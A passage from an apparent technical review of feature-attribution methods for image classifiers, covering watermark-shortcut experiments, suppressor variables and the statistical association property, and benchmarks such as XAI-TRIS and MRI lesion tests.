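| Suppression, or use of the watermark to remove noise | Higher for balanced networks than for those trained without watermarks, and probably a little below the confounded ones |
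| Novelty | High only for networks that never saw a watermark in training |
| Salience, or low-level visual prominence | High for all networks whenever the watermark is present |

The averages for pictures with the watermark, taken over cats and dogs, were as follows.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
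| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2 for every method and type of network. Salience fits this pattern best. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether training had made the watermark informative (confounded data) or uninformative (balanced data) explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied between pictures.

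The figure of 2% to 3% understates the effect of training, because the calculation pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the large difference between them counts as unexplained variation. With LRP-αβ, adding the watermark raised relative importance by 1.0 for the confounded networks and by 0.7 for the balanced ones, a difference of about 40%. With Integrated Gradients the difference was about 14%. A program that compares many maps might be able to use such differences, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting shortcuts unknown to the user. But a person looking at a single map would see a highlighted watermark for either kind of network.

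### Bright pixels and large numbers

"Salience" could mean sharp edges or high pixel values. To tell them apart, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colours, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks did equally well, but the watermark now lowered the relative importance that SHAP and LRP-ε assigned to its area. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks, and no visible shift for the third group. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as the edge filter did.

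Multiplication by the pixel value explains much of this. Integrated Gradients and SHAP multiply gradients by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which is 0 here, and LRP-ε does nearly the same in simple networks. A light watermark has high values in the usual encoding and low values in the inverted one.

However, inverting the colours also changes the image that the attribution method uses for comparison. A baseline of 0 is a black image in one encoding and a white image in the other, and a light watermark differs little from white. Part of the reversal may therefore correctly reflect the change of baseline. Users may still misread the heatmap, because they rarely think about how the software encodes white.

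In a second experiment, the researchers used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and varied the lightness of whole pictures. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version depended heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 96.8 on confounded test data to 64.3 on balanced data.

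The researchers split each picture into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much importance went to lightness. In the confounded data, darkness was as good a sign of an animal as brightness was of a vehicle, so a score based on information should give lightness equal importance in dark and bright pictures. For every type of network, all methods except Deconvolution gave lightness more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones. An unusually dark picture is as striking to a person as an unusually bright one, so these scores depend more on the size of the pixel values than on how striking the picture is. Deconvolution came closest to the desired result, giving lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures, and only for the confounded networks. Yet it is one of the methods known for failing the randomisation check.

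### Networks that respond to a mark they never saw

Clark and colleagues conclude that these attributions depend mostly on the test picture and are largely independent of the model. Their AUROC table suggests a different reading of some of the results. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on pictures without them, 87.1 when half of the pictures had one, and 84.7 when most of the watermarked pictures were of dogs, so the watermark affected their outputs. Part of the effect may come from the watermark covering the animal, but the larger loss when it was mostly on dogs suggests that it also pushed the output towards "cat". *Introduction to Computer Vision* reports a similar effect in a textbook experiment, where adding a white square reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 83.5% for a network that had never seen the square in training.

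The watermark also received its highest scores in these networks. Those scores could be faithful if the attribution is meant to show what changes the model's output. They would be wrong only as a statement about which features predicted the label in the training data. The paper's "information" hypothesis is about the training data, so rejecting it does not show that attributions are unfaithful to the model.

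The balanced networks are better evidence for salience, because the watermark still scored well above average even though their AUROC hardly changed across the three kinds of test data. But a network with a stable AUROC may still use the watermark's pixels, for instance to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. Editing those pixels alone would then change the output.

### How to separate salience from a real response

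The experiment already contains the pictures needed to settle this. Each test picture exists with and without the watermark, so for each network one can compute

Δf = f(picture with watermark) − f(picture without watermark),

where f is the same class score that the attribution explains. If the attribution is faithful, the watermark's score should generally rise and fall with the size of Δf. If salience drives it, the score should follow brightness and contrast even where Δf is close to zero. To keep the two apart, a benchmark would need marks that are equally visible but affect the output differently, and marks with the same effect that differ in visibility. Clark and colleagues report accuracy but not Δf, and no published reply seems to have filled the gap.

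Such a test should also keep the signs of the scores. Relative importance uses absolute values, so large positive and negative scores count as importance even if they cancel out. Absolute values also discard the signs, which were the part of an Integrated Gradients map that changed most in the 2018 randomisation check.

Two of the planted-signal experiments come close to this test. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms for networks whose predictions rarely switched because of the tag, though the output scores may still have shifted. Yang and Kim adjusted the dog in their images so that it barely changed the output scores. In one example, the dog moved the network's vector of class scores by a distance of 0.2, compared with a total vector length of 31.9. Most methods still highlighted such dogs, which is good evidence that those methods are unfaithful, although one part of the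 dog could in principle have raised the output while another lowered it.

Other results are hard to explain by salience alone. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the share of attribution on a planted patch rose with the proportion of training images that contained it. The patch looked the same throughout, so its visibility cannot explain the increase. Those maps are not ordinary attributions, because they show which parts of the training images influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM does produce ordinary attributions, and its map peaked in the empty corner where a marker was missing, although an edge filter would have highlighted nothing there.

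*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compared 17 maps with a random map for a network that detects AI-generated images. The researchers altered the highest-scoring areas and measured the effect on the output. On locally edited photographs, 12 of the 17 maps beat the random map, but an edge map did not clearly do so. An earlier test with a different detector gave a negative result, so the maps' success depended on the network.

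Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, the two methods that most clearly passed the 2018 check, so the cats-and-dogs result may not extend to them. They used small networks with three convolutional layers and ran each method with its default settings. The defaults are reasonable, because tuning a method requires known answers that users do not have.

Larger networks may not give better maps. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2022) varied training settings and inputs and measured the effects on both the explanation and the prediction. The relationship was far from ideal, and it was worse for networks that performed better. Methods that work well on photographs may also not work well on other images. On brain scans, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) found that Grad-CAM often missed the relevant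 region and LRP highlighted many irrelevant ones, while SmoothGrad did better.

Someone who finds a highlighted watermark should test whether the model relies on it by editing it out, then adding it to pictures of another class, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) includes this kind of test in its audit. It uses attributions to locate possible shortcuts, then masks those areas or suppresses the corresponding features inside the trained network to see whether the network's performance changes.

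## Should a correct attribution exclude features unrelated to the target?

Editing a feature can show that a model relies on it, but models sometimes rely on features that are unrelated to the target. In the three-feature example, the best predictor subtracts the instrument's error N from the blood-test reading, although N is unrelated to the infection. Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution should not mark such a feature, called a suppressor, as important, because people will assume that a highlighted feature carries information about the target.

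Their criterion is the statistical association property (SAP). An attribution method has the SAP if, for every feature Xⱼ,

the score of Xⱼ indicates importance ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent.

Two variables are dependent if knowing the value of one changes the probabilities of the other's values. Variables can be dependent without being correlated. For example, if X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and Y = X², then X determines Y, but their correlation is 0.

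The SAP allows a method to give zero to a feature that is associated with the target, since the model may not use that feature. Even a method that scored every feature zero would have the SAP. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed the criterion as a preliminary definition that limits which features a method may highlight.

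### A suppressor in a two-feature model

In their 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give a suppressor in a very simple case. The target Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model receives two features:

X₁ = Y + H₁

X₂ = H₂.

H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with mean 0, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Both are independent of Y, so only X₁ contains any signal.

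X₂ is still useful because it helps to predict the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ given X₂ is (cs₁/s₂)X₂, and subtracting it from X₁ leaves

X₁ − (cs₁/s₂)X₂ = Y + R.

The remaining noise R has variance s₁²(1 − c²) and is independent of X₂, so X₂ has nothing more to contribute. The best classifier therefore predicts 1 when this difference is positive and −1 otherwise. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number does not change any decision. If we scale them so that their squares add up to 1, the weights are

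w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²).

For example, let s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.5 and c = 0.8. Then α = 0.53, and the weights are 0.53 for X₁ and −0.85 for X₂. The best classifier using X₁ alone is right 84% of the time, and adding X₂ raises this to 95%.

The suppressor, X₂, has the larger weight here, but this depends on the units. If both features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, X₁ has the larger weight. The weight of X₂ is still far from zero, and no choice of units can make it zero.

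The table shows the scores for this example.

| Method | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Formula for X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | −0.85 | −αcs₁/s₂ |
| Permutation importance | 1.42 | 0.36 | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Pixel flipping | 0.86 | 0.18 | α²c²s₁² |
| Partial dependence (slope) | 0.53 | −0.85 | −αcs₁/s₂ |
| Pattern | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear model equals its weights. Permutation importance, measured here as the increase in squared error, is positive because a shuffled X₂ no longer matches the noise in X₁, so subtracting it adds noise instead of removing it.

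Pixel flipping is a form of the deletion test for attributions. Here it sets a feature's weight to zero and measures the increase in error, so a method would score higher for highlighting the suppressor.

Partial dependence is the model's average output at each value of one feature, with the other feature drawn from its overall distribution. This ignores the dependence between X₁ and X₂, so the average falls as X₂ rises. If we instead average over only the cases with a given value of X₂, the average stays constant as X₂ rises, because X₁ changes along with X₂ and the two effects cancel.

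Wilming and colleagues also found non-zero scores for the suppressor with LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual forms of SHAP.

### Why the Pattern method gives zero

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed the Pattern method in 2014 for linear models of brain-imaging data. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the suppressor this is

Cov(X₂, f) = w₁cs₁s₂ + w₂s₂² = αcs₁s₂ − αcs₁s₂ = 0.

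The two terms cancel because the output is a multiple of Y + R, and both Y and R are independent of X₂. For X₁, the covariance is α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)), or 0.72. Wilming and colleagues give αs₁²(1 − c²), which leaves out the part due to Y, but the covariance for X₂ is still zero.

The cancellation requires the model to subtract exactly the right amount of noise. The model f = X₁, for example, ignores X₂. Its covariance with X₂ is cs₁s₂ = 0.4, so Pattern gives X₂ a positive score, although X₂ is also unrelated to the target. If a model subtracts some noise but too little, X₂ still gets a positive score, only a smaller one. Models can easily subtract too little in practice, because many training procedures penalise large weights.

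Computing the covariance with the target instead of the output would give X₂ a score of zero for every model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) rejects this because the scores would explain the task and not the model. Pattern is a compromise between explaining the task and explaining the model, and it can fail to satisfy the SAP when the model is poorly fitted.

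Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2018) extended Pattern from linear models to neural networks with PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use estimated patterns when passing scores back through the layers. Both methods work well on linear problems but less reliably on non-linear ones. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that add up a separate curve for each feature, and applies it to criminal-justice and hospital data.

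*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analysed several ways of removing the correlations between features before training, using the same two-feature model. Only one of them, partial regression, removed the suppressor's influence.

### The case for excluding suppressors

The argument for the SAP is that people can draw false conclusions when an attribution highlights a feature unrelated to the target. The 2021 paper by Wilming and colleagues describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, with a blood marker whose normal level depends on sex, as blood pressure depends on age in the earlier example. If an attribution highlights sex, a doctor may wrongly conclude that one sex is more likely to have the disease. A doctor who knows that this is false may instead conclude, also wrongly, that the model is faulty.

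An attribution that highlights a suppressor can mislead scientific researchers. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. If the attribution highlights both regions, researchers could end up studying the unaffected one.

Bias audits face a similar problem. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex or race, to remove its influence from the prediction. Suppose the wording of a test gives one group higher scores, although both groups are equally able. A good model subtracts this advantage, which requires each applicant's group as an input. An auditor who had the attribute deleted because it was highlighted would restore the unfair advantage.

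These examples show that people can be wrong to infer that a highlighted feature is informative, but not how often they make that inference. Wilming and colleagues believe people typically make it, but did not test this on users. One could instead warn users that a high score only means that the model relies on the feature. That would prevent the false conclusion, but a doctor or auditor would still not know which highlighted features carry information about the target.

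### The model does rely on the suppressor

One objection to the SAP is that a zero score hides the model's dependence on a feature. In the numerical example, suppose the instrument that measures X₂ breaks and returns random readings with the usual spread. The model's accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, which is worse than the 84% that a model without X₂ can reach. If the instrument instead reads one unit too high, accuracy falls to 58%. An engineer who relied on the zero score that Pattern gives X₂ would have no reason to monitor this instrument.

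Wilming and colleagues respond that correlated features cannot vary independently. Changing X₂ while leaving X₁ alone produces cases unlike the training data, so it reveals little about how the model behaves in normal use. This is reasonable if the data keep their usual structure. But a broken instrument can change X₂ without changing X₁, and people often want explanations because they worry about such failures.

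Haufe and colleagues accept that some users, such as a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, need to know every feature the model relies on. They claim the SAP is necessary for diagnosis, discovery and choosing interventions, but not for every purpose.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) starts from the opposite requirement. It proposes as a minimal axiom that a feature is important only if the model performs worse without it, a condition that a suppressor meets. In the three-feature example, only E satisfies both this axiom and the SAP. N satisfies only the axiom, while C, the cause that the model ignores, could receive a score under the SAP but not under the axiom.

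The 2021 paper suggests combining the two approaches by keeping only features that are both associated with the target and highlighted by a conventional method. In this example, only E would remain. Reporting the two results separately would be more informative, because a feature that the model relies on but that isn't associated with the target is probably a suppressor. The engineer would then know to monitor the instrument, and the doctor would know not to treat its error as a symptom.

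### Features that are informative only together

In an exclusive-or (XOR), the target Y is 1 when exactly one of two features, X₁ and X₂, is 1. If the features are independent coin flips, Y is 1 half the time whatever the value of X₁, and likewise for X₂. Each feature alone is therefore independent of Y, although together they determine it. Taken literally, the SAP would require a score of zero for both features, even if the model being explained is always right.

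*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a variant with three features. A hidden coin flip decides whether Y equals X₁ XOR X₂ or X₁ XOR X₃. The best possible model is right 75% of the time, but any measure of association that is zero for independent variables is zero for all three features.

The 2021 paper acknowledged that classes may differ only in how features depend on one another, and left this case for later work. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) addressed it in *XAI-TRIS* by rewording the requirement, so that an important feature is one that has a statistical association with the target "or is associated to it by construction".

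One of their benchmarks needs the extra clause. Every image contains a T shape and an L shape. In one class, both shapes are lighter than the background or both are darker, while in the other class one is lighter and one is darker. The benchmark treats the pixels of both shapes as the correct answer. But the T is lighter in half of the images in each class, so none of its pixels indicates the class on its own. *XAI-TRIS* states that this ground truth matches the 2021 definition, but it doesn't for these XOR images.

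The new wording produces a sensible answer for this benchmark, but it does not explain why suppressors should be excluded. A designer puts a suppressor into the data by construction too. A suppressor also behaves like an XOR feature statistically: each is independent of the target alone and becomes dependent on it once another feature is known. In some cases, the data cannot distinguish them at all. Compare two processes:

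- X₁ and X₂ are coin flips, and Y = X₁ XOR X₂.
- Y and X₂ are coin flips, and X₁ = Y XOR X₂.

The second process is a simple form of encryption, where Y is the secret, X₂ is the key and X₁ is the coded message. The key is unrelated to the secret and only helps decode the message, so it is a suppressor. In the first process, X₂ is a cause of the target. Both processes produce the same four combinations of values, each with probability ¼, so no statistical test could determine whether X₂ should receive a score.

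"By construction" must therefore refer to the process that produced the data, and even the designer's program may not settle the matter. A program could set the shade of the T by a coin flip and then set the shade of the L to fit the label, which would make the T a suppressor. Another program could set both shades together, given the label, and produce exactly the same kind of images.

### Restating the property with a causal graph

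Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, agree that scoring features one at a time is insufficient. They represent the causal process with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Under their version of the SAP, a feature must score zero if every path between it and the target contains a collider. In the first XOR process, an arrow leads from X₂ to Y, so X₂ may receive a nonzero score. In the encryption process, the only path between the key and the target runs through the coded message, which is a collider, so the key must score zero.

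Their main example concerns a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise.

Diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. The amount of carbohydrate a patient eats at breakfast does not affect whether they have diabetes, but it changes how a doctor should interpret their glucose reading. With a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if the carbohydrate intake was 20, and below 0.1% if it was 110. A Shapley value that compares predictions with and without each observed feature therefore gives a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could easily take to mean that eating carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

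Martin and Haufe change how the calculation treats the other features. When scoring Xⱼ alongside a set of features S, their method sets S from outside instead of observing it:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

Setting the glucose level by hand breaks its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so knowing about the breakfast no longer helps and the breakfast feature scores zero. Glucose still gets credit for being more informative once the doctor knows about the breakfast. The method averages these differences over all sets S, as an ordinary Shapley value does.

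It also gives both features a score in the first XOR process. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a target that is the product of two features. Their example works if the features take the values −1 and 1, but not with the printed values of 0 and 1, which let each feature help predict the product by itself.

This version handles XOR properly, but it requires a causal graph, which researchers usually do not know, and assumes that the graph contains every confounder. It is also hard to apply to images, where the same pixel can show different things in different pictures. Because the scores concern the target and not a particular model's output, the engineer would not learn about the broken instrument from them.

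Gjølbye and colleagues take another route that does not require a graph. Their method, PatternLocal, looks for associations near the case it explains. In their test, S₁, S₂ and D are independent noise variables, and

X₁ = S₁ + D, X₂ = S₂ − D, X₃ = D, Y = sign(S₁S₂).

X₃ is a suppressor, and the other two features are informative only together. But among cases where S₂ is positive, a larger S₁ makes Y more likely to be positive. X₁ is therefore associated with the target in that neighbourhood but not overall.

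PatternLocal fits a local linear model, as LIME does, and then scores each feature by its covariance with that model's output, giving more weight to nearby cases. In simulations, it gave X₃ a score of almost zero, whereas LIME, the gradient and a version of SHAP gave it substantial scores.

The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The paper's proof that X₃ scores exactly zero uses covariances from the whole dataset, so it holds only for a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the weighting makes the features vary almost independently, and the suppressor's score moves back towards its gradient. Gjølbye and colleagues used known correct answers to tune the settings in their benchmarks, which is impossible with ordinary data.

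### What association leaves open

Haufe and colleagues describe the SAP as necessary but not sufficient. It does not distinguish causes of the target from effects of the target, or from features linked to the target by a confounder. A method with the SAP could therefore still lead a doctor to treat a symptom or a developer to trust a shortcut.

Association is not strictly necessary for choosing interventions either. Suppose a drug reduces the risk of death from 40% to 20% in severe cases, and doctors give it to all severe patients and no mild ones. If mild patients also have a 20% risk, the death rate is 20% in both groups. The drug is then independent of the outcome, so the SAP would exclude it, even though it halves the risk for the patients who take it. Wilming and colleagues recognise that effects can cancel but consider this largely irrelevant in practice. Exact cancellation must be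 rare. Partial cancellation is more plausible, since doctors give treatments to sicker patients, and it could make a real effect too weak to detect. The version based on a causal graph avoids this problem because the graph has an arrow from the drug to the outcome.

Exact independence is also rare, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the second feature in the numerical example contains a trace of signal, so that X₂ = 0.01Y + H₂. Its correlation with the target is only 0.02, but its weight in the best classifier is still −0.85. With tens of thousands of cases, a significance test would usually detect the association, and under the SAP, X₂ could then receive any score. A benchmark designer can avoid this by making the suppressor exactly independent of the target. With real data, someone has to choose a threshold below which an association counts as none.

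## How do methods score when the informative features are known?

With simulated data, nobody has to choose a threshold for association, because the designer decides which features carry information about the target. In their 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues used small images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image x is a sum of three parts:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η.

Here y is the label, −1 or 1, and ρ is a random number unrelated to it. The signal pattern a determines how strongly each pixel responds to y, and the distractor pattern d determines how strongly it responds to ρ. The noise η is correlated between pixels. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ add up to 1. The signal affects the upper left and lower left corners of the image, and the distractor affects the upper left and upper right.

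The pixels in the upper right corner contain no information about the label, but a classifier can use them to subtract the distractor from the upper left. This makes them suppressors. The ground truth includes only the pixels that the signal affects.

### Which methods rejected the suppressors

Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfect at the highest strength, λ₁ = 0.08, and scored the attribution maps with two metrics, AUROC and PREC90. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel has a higher absolute score than a randomly chosen other pixel. PREC90 is the share of signal pixels among the pixels above a cut-off, which is set so that at least 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below it. PREC90 gives little weight to signal pixels with low scores, because a model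 may not use every signal pixel.

Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and FIRM came close to perfect scores at the highest signal strength. FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with the value of one feature. LIME and two versions of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, where random scores would give 0.5. SHAP and LRP scored in between, even though the researchers ran SHAP with a setting that allows for correlated features. In one example dataset, permutation importance and LRP gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal. The failures became worse when the researchers removed the signal from the lower left, so that every informative pixel also contained the distractor.

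The four successful methods are closely related. For a linear model, PatternNet is the same calculation as Pattern, FIRM differs only in how it scales each feature, and PatternAttribution builds on PatternNet. Their success also follows largely from the benchmark's design. For the best linear classifier, the covariance between each pixel and the output is proportional to a, the pattern that defines the correct answer. The covariance between each pixel and the label would score just as well, and computing it doesn't require a model. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the other methods highlight suppressors, but weak evidence that the successful ones describe the classifier.

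PatternNet's and PatternAttribution's maps for single images raise the same doubt, because they closely matched the average over all images and barely resembled the image they were meant to explain.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark by Clark and colleagues whose XOR task appeared in the previous section, extends the test to neural networks. Its four tasks use images of 64 by 64 pixels that contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris.

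| Task | Difference between the classes | Correct pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | Both places, because a missing shape is informative too |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, multiplied with the background | Both places |
| Translation and rotation | A T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations | The shape in that image |
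| XOR | A T and an L in fixed places, with the same sign or opposite signs | Both shapes |

Each task comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which pixels are independent; correlated noise, which is heavily blurred white noise; and greyscale versions of photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. This makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. A parameter α sets the weight of the shapes, and the background has weight 1 − α.

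Blurring makes neighbouring background pixels similar, so a network can use the pixels next to a shape to estimate the background underneath it. These neighbouring pixels are suppressors, and the networks seem to have used them. In the linear task, accuracy was 88% to 90% on white noise with α = 0.03, but about 100% on correlated noise with a lower α of 0.02.

Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and required at least 80% accuracy. They tested 16 attribution methods against four baselines that ignore the model: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random numbers, and the image itself.

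### Three ways to score a map

The benchmark's three metrics all use absolute attribution scores. Precision is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that are important, where k is the number of important pixels. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of the total attribution that falls on important pixels, the same quantity as Attr% in the watermark experiments.

The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats the attribution as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to move them until they cover the important pixels evenly. Moving an amount m over a distance r costs m × r. The score is

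1 − (lowest total cost) / (largest distance between two pixels),

so 1 is perfect.

Suppose the top-left and top-middle pixels of a 3 by 3 image are important, and a map puts 40% of its attribution on each of them and 20% on the top-right pixel. Each important pixel should have 50%, so half of the 20% has to move one pixel, to the top-middle, and the other half two pixels, to the top-left. Multiplying each share by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. The largest distance between two pixels in the image is √8 ≈ 2.83, so the score is 1 − 0.3/2.83 = 0.89.

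| Map | Precision | IMA | EMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% on each important pixel, 20% on the top-right pixel | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 40% on each important pixel, 20% on the bottom-right pixel | 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 100% on the top-left pixel | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |

The last row assumes that the tie for second place goes to an unimportant pixel. The map in that row has no false positives, but its EMD score is no better than that of a map with a fifth of its attribution in the far corner.

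### What the methods scored on XAI-TRIS

No method was best overall, because scores varied greatly with the task and the network. Correlated backgrounds usually gave lower scores than white noise. The drop was clearest for IMA in the translation and rotation task, and Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. The shapes in that task were also fainter on correlated noise than on white noise (α = 0.375 instead of 0.575), which complicates the comparison, but in the XOR task α was 0.1 for both backgrounds.

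The Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on correlated backgrounds in the translation and rotation task and the XOR task. It has an advantage because it detects edges, and these images show sharp-edged shapes on blurred backgrounds. A map can therefore score well on these tasks without containing any information about the network. The attribution methods may also have scored lower because they faithfully highlighted suppressors that the networks used.

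Clark's later experiments with watermarks on images of cats and dogs also make high scores harder to interpret, because the important pixels in XAI-TRIS are often the most visible ones. In a March 2026 presentation, Clark and colleagues list salience as a challenge for existing benchmarks.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task and best of all in the XOR task, where both shapes are always in the same places. They did worse when the shapes moved. This fits the earlier observation that their maps mostly reflect the training data as a whole.

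Networks with similar accuracy often received very different explanation scores. The convolutional network's maps were better than the fully connected network's in the translation and rotation task, but worse in the multiplicative and XOR tasks. Clark and colleagues warn that users may not expect such differences. But the maps ought to differ if the networks use different pixels.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

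*Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test. The researchers took MRI slices of the brains of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial white lesions to each slice. The lesions in a slice are either all compact or all irregular, and the network has to classify the slice by lesion type. The type depends on 4πA/p², where A is a lesion's area and p its perimeter. This ratio is 1 for a circle, above 0.8 for compact lesions and below 0.4 for irregular ones.

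The lesion pixels are the correct answer, and methods are scored on precision. Brain tissue outside the lesions can act as a suppressor by helping the network remove the background. However, *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a shared testing platform, points out that neither this dataset nor XAI-TRIS specifies exactly how much suppression is present.

The researchers mainly studied how the maps are affected by pre-training, which means training a network on another task first, usually one with more data. One version of the network first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other to tell male from female brains in MRI slices without lesions. The researchers then retrained anywhere from one block of layers to the whole network on the lesion task, leaving any other layers unchanged.

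All networks except those with the least retraining exceeded 90% accuracy, and those pre-trained on ImageNet were more accurate. Yet when Oliveira and colleagues compared networks of similar accuracy, every attribution method gave better maps after MRI pre-training. With only one or two blocks retrained, the maps were worse after ImageNet pre-training even without matching the networks for accuracy. Deconvolution maps were affected most and often showed a regular grid across the brain. More retraining generally improved the maps, although the trend sometimes levelled off or reversed. Individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even among correctly classified slices.

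Oliveira and colleagues suggest that what the network learned from photographs interferes with the attribution methods. A partly frozen network may instead be responding to brain structures outside the lesions, in which case maps that highlight those structures would be correct. Matching the networks' accuracy does not rule this out.

### Methods designed to ignore suppressors

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal, the method that scores each feature by its covariance with a local linear model, on XAI-TRIS. It clearly beat ten alternatives in the XOR task, and also in the translation and rotation task when the noise was white. With correlated noise in the latter task, it still beat the other attribution methods, but the edge filters did as well or better.

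In another experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues kept the signal strength fixed in the XOR task and gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise. The other methods got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is good evidence that it reduces the effect of suppressors. But in the example maps, its advantage was clearest with white noise, which contains no suppressors. Part of the gain must come from something else, probably averaging over many training images, which removes noise from the map. Averaging works best when the same pixel means the same thing in every image, so they warn that the method may fail on natural photographs.

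The results on the brain scans were much worse. In the table, the transport cost is the EMD cost divided by the largest distance (lower is better), and the share on lesions is the IMA. Gjølbye and colleagues first used the whole map, then only the areas with scores above 0.9 out of 1.

| Method | Cost, whole map | Share on lesions, whole map | Cost, scores above 0.9 | Share on lesions, scores above 0.9 |
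|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3% | 0.102 | 17% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 3% | 0.196 | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 11% | 0.166 | 46% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 10% | 0.158 | 45% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 7% | 0.171 | 20% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4% | 0.185 | 0% |

On the whole map, PatternLocal and LIME were the two worst methods, behind even the edge filters. This is partly because both scored superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, instead of single pixels. A patch that contains part of a lesion also contains healthy tissue. Above the 0.9 threshold, PatternLocal had the lowest cost, but Integrated Gradients still put a much larger share of its attribution on lesions. Results for Integrated Gradients varied widely around the averages, and its few highest scores were right only about half the time. These results do not support the paper's conclusion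 that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

Tuning against the known correct answers also favoured PatternLocal. Each search ran 200 trials and could adjust up to four settings for PatternLocal but only one for LIME. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation had no settings to tune.

PatternGAM, from the 2025 paper on additive models by Clark and colleagues, applies the same idea to each feature's curve fᵢ. It scores feature i by

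Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), output) / Var(output),

where the output is the sum of the curves. For example, let Y and D be independent, x₁ = Y + D and x₂ = e^D. The model x₁ − ln x₂ recovers Y exactly. Its curve for x₂ is far from flat, and a reader could easily conclude that x₂ predicts Y. But the curve contributes −D, which has no covariance with Y, so x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 1.

Using the curve instead of the raw feature matters when the relationship is nonlinear. In the earlier example, where the target is the square of a feature, the raw feature has no covariance with a perfect model's output, but its curve does, so PatternGAM gives the feature a nonzero score.

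Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM improves significantly on popular attribution methods, and on reading the model's curves directly, when tested on XAI-TRIS. They measured the improvement with a new version of the EMD that does not penalise a map for leaving out important pixels. PatternGAM only explains additive models, so it cannot explain a convolutional network.

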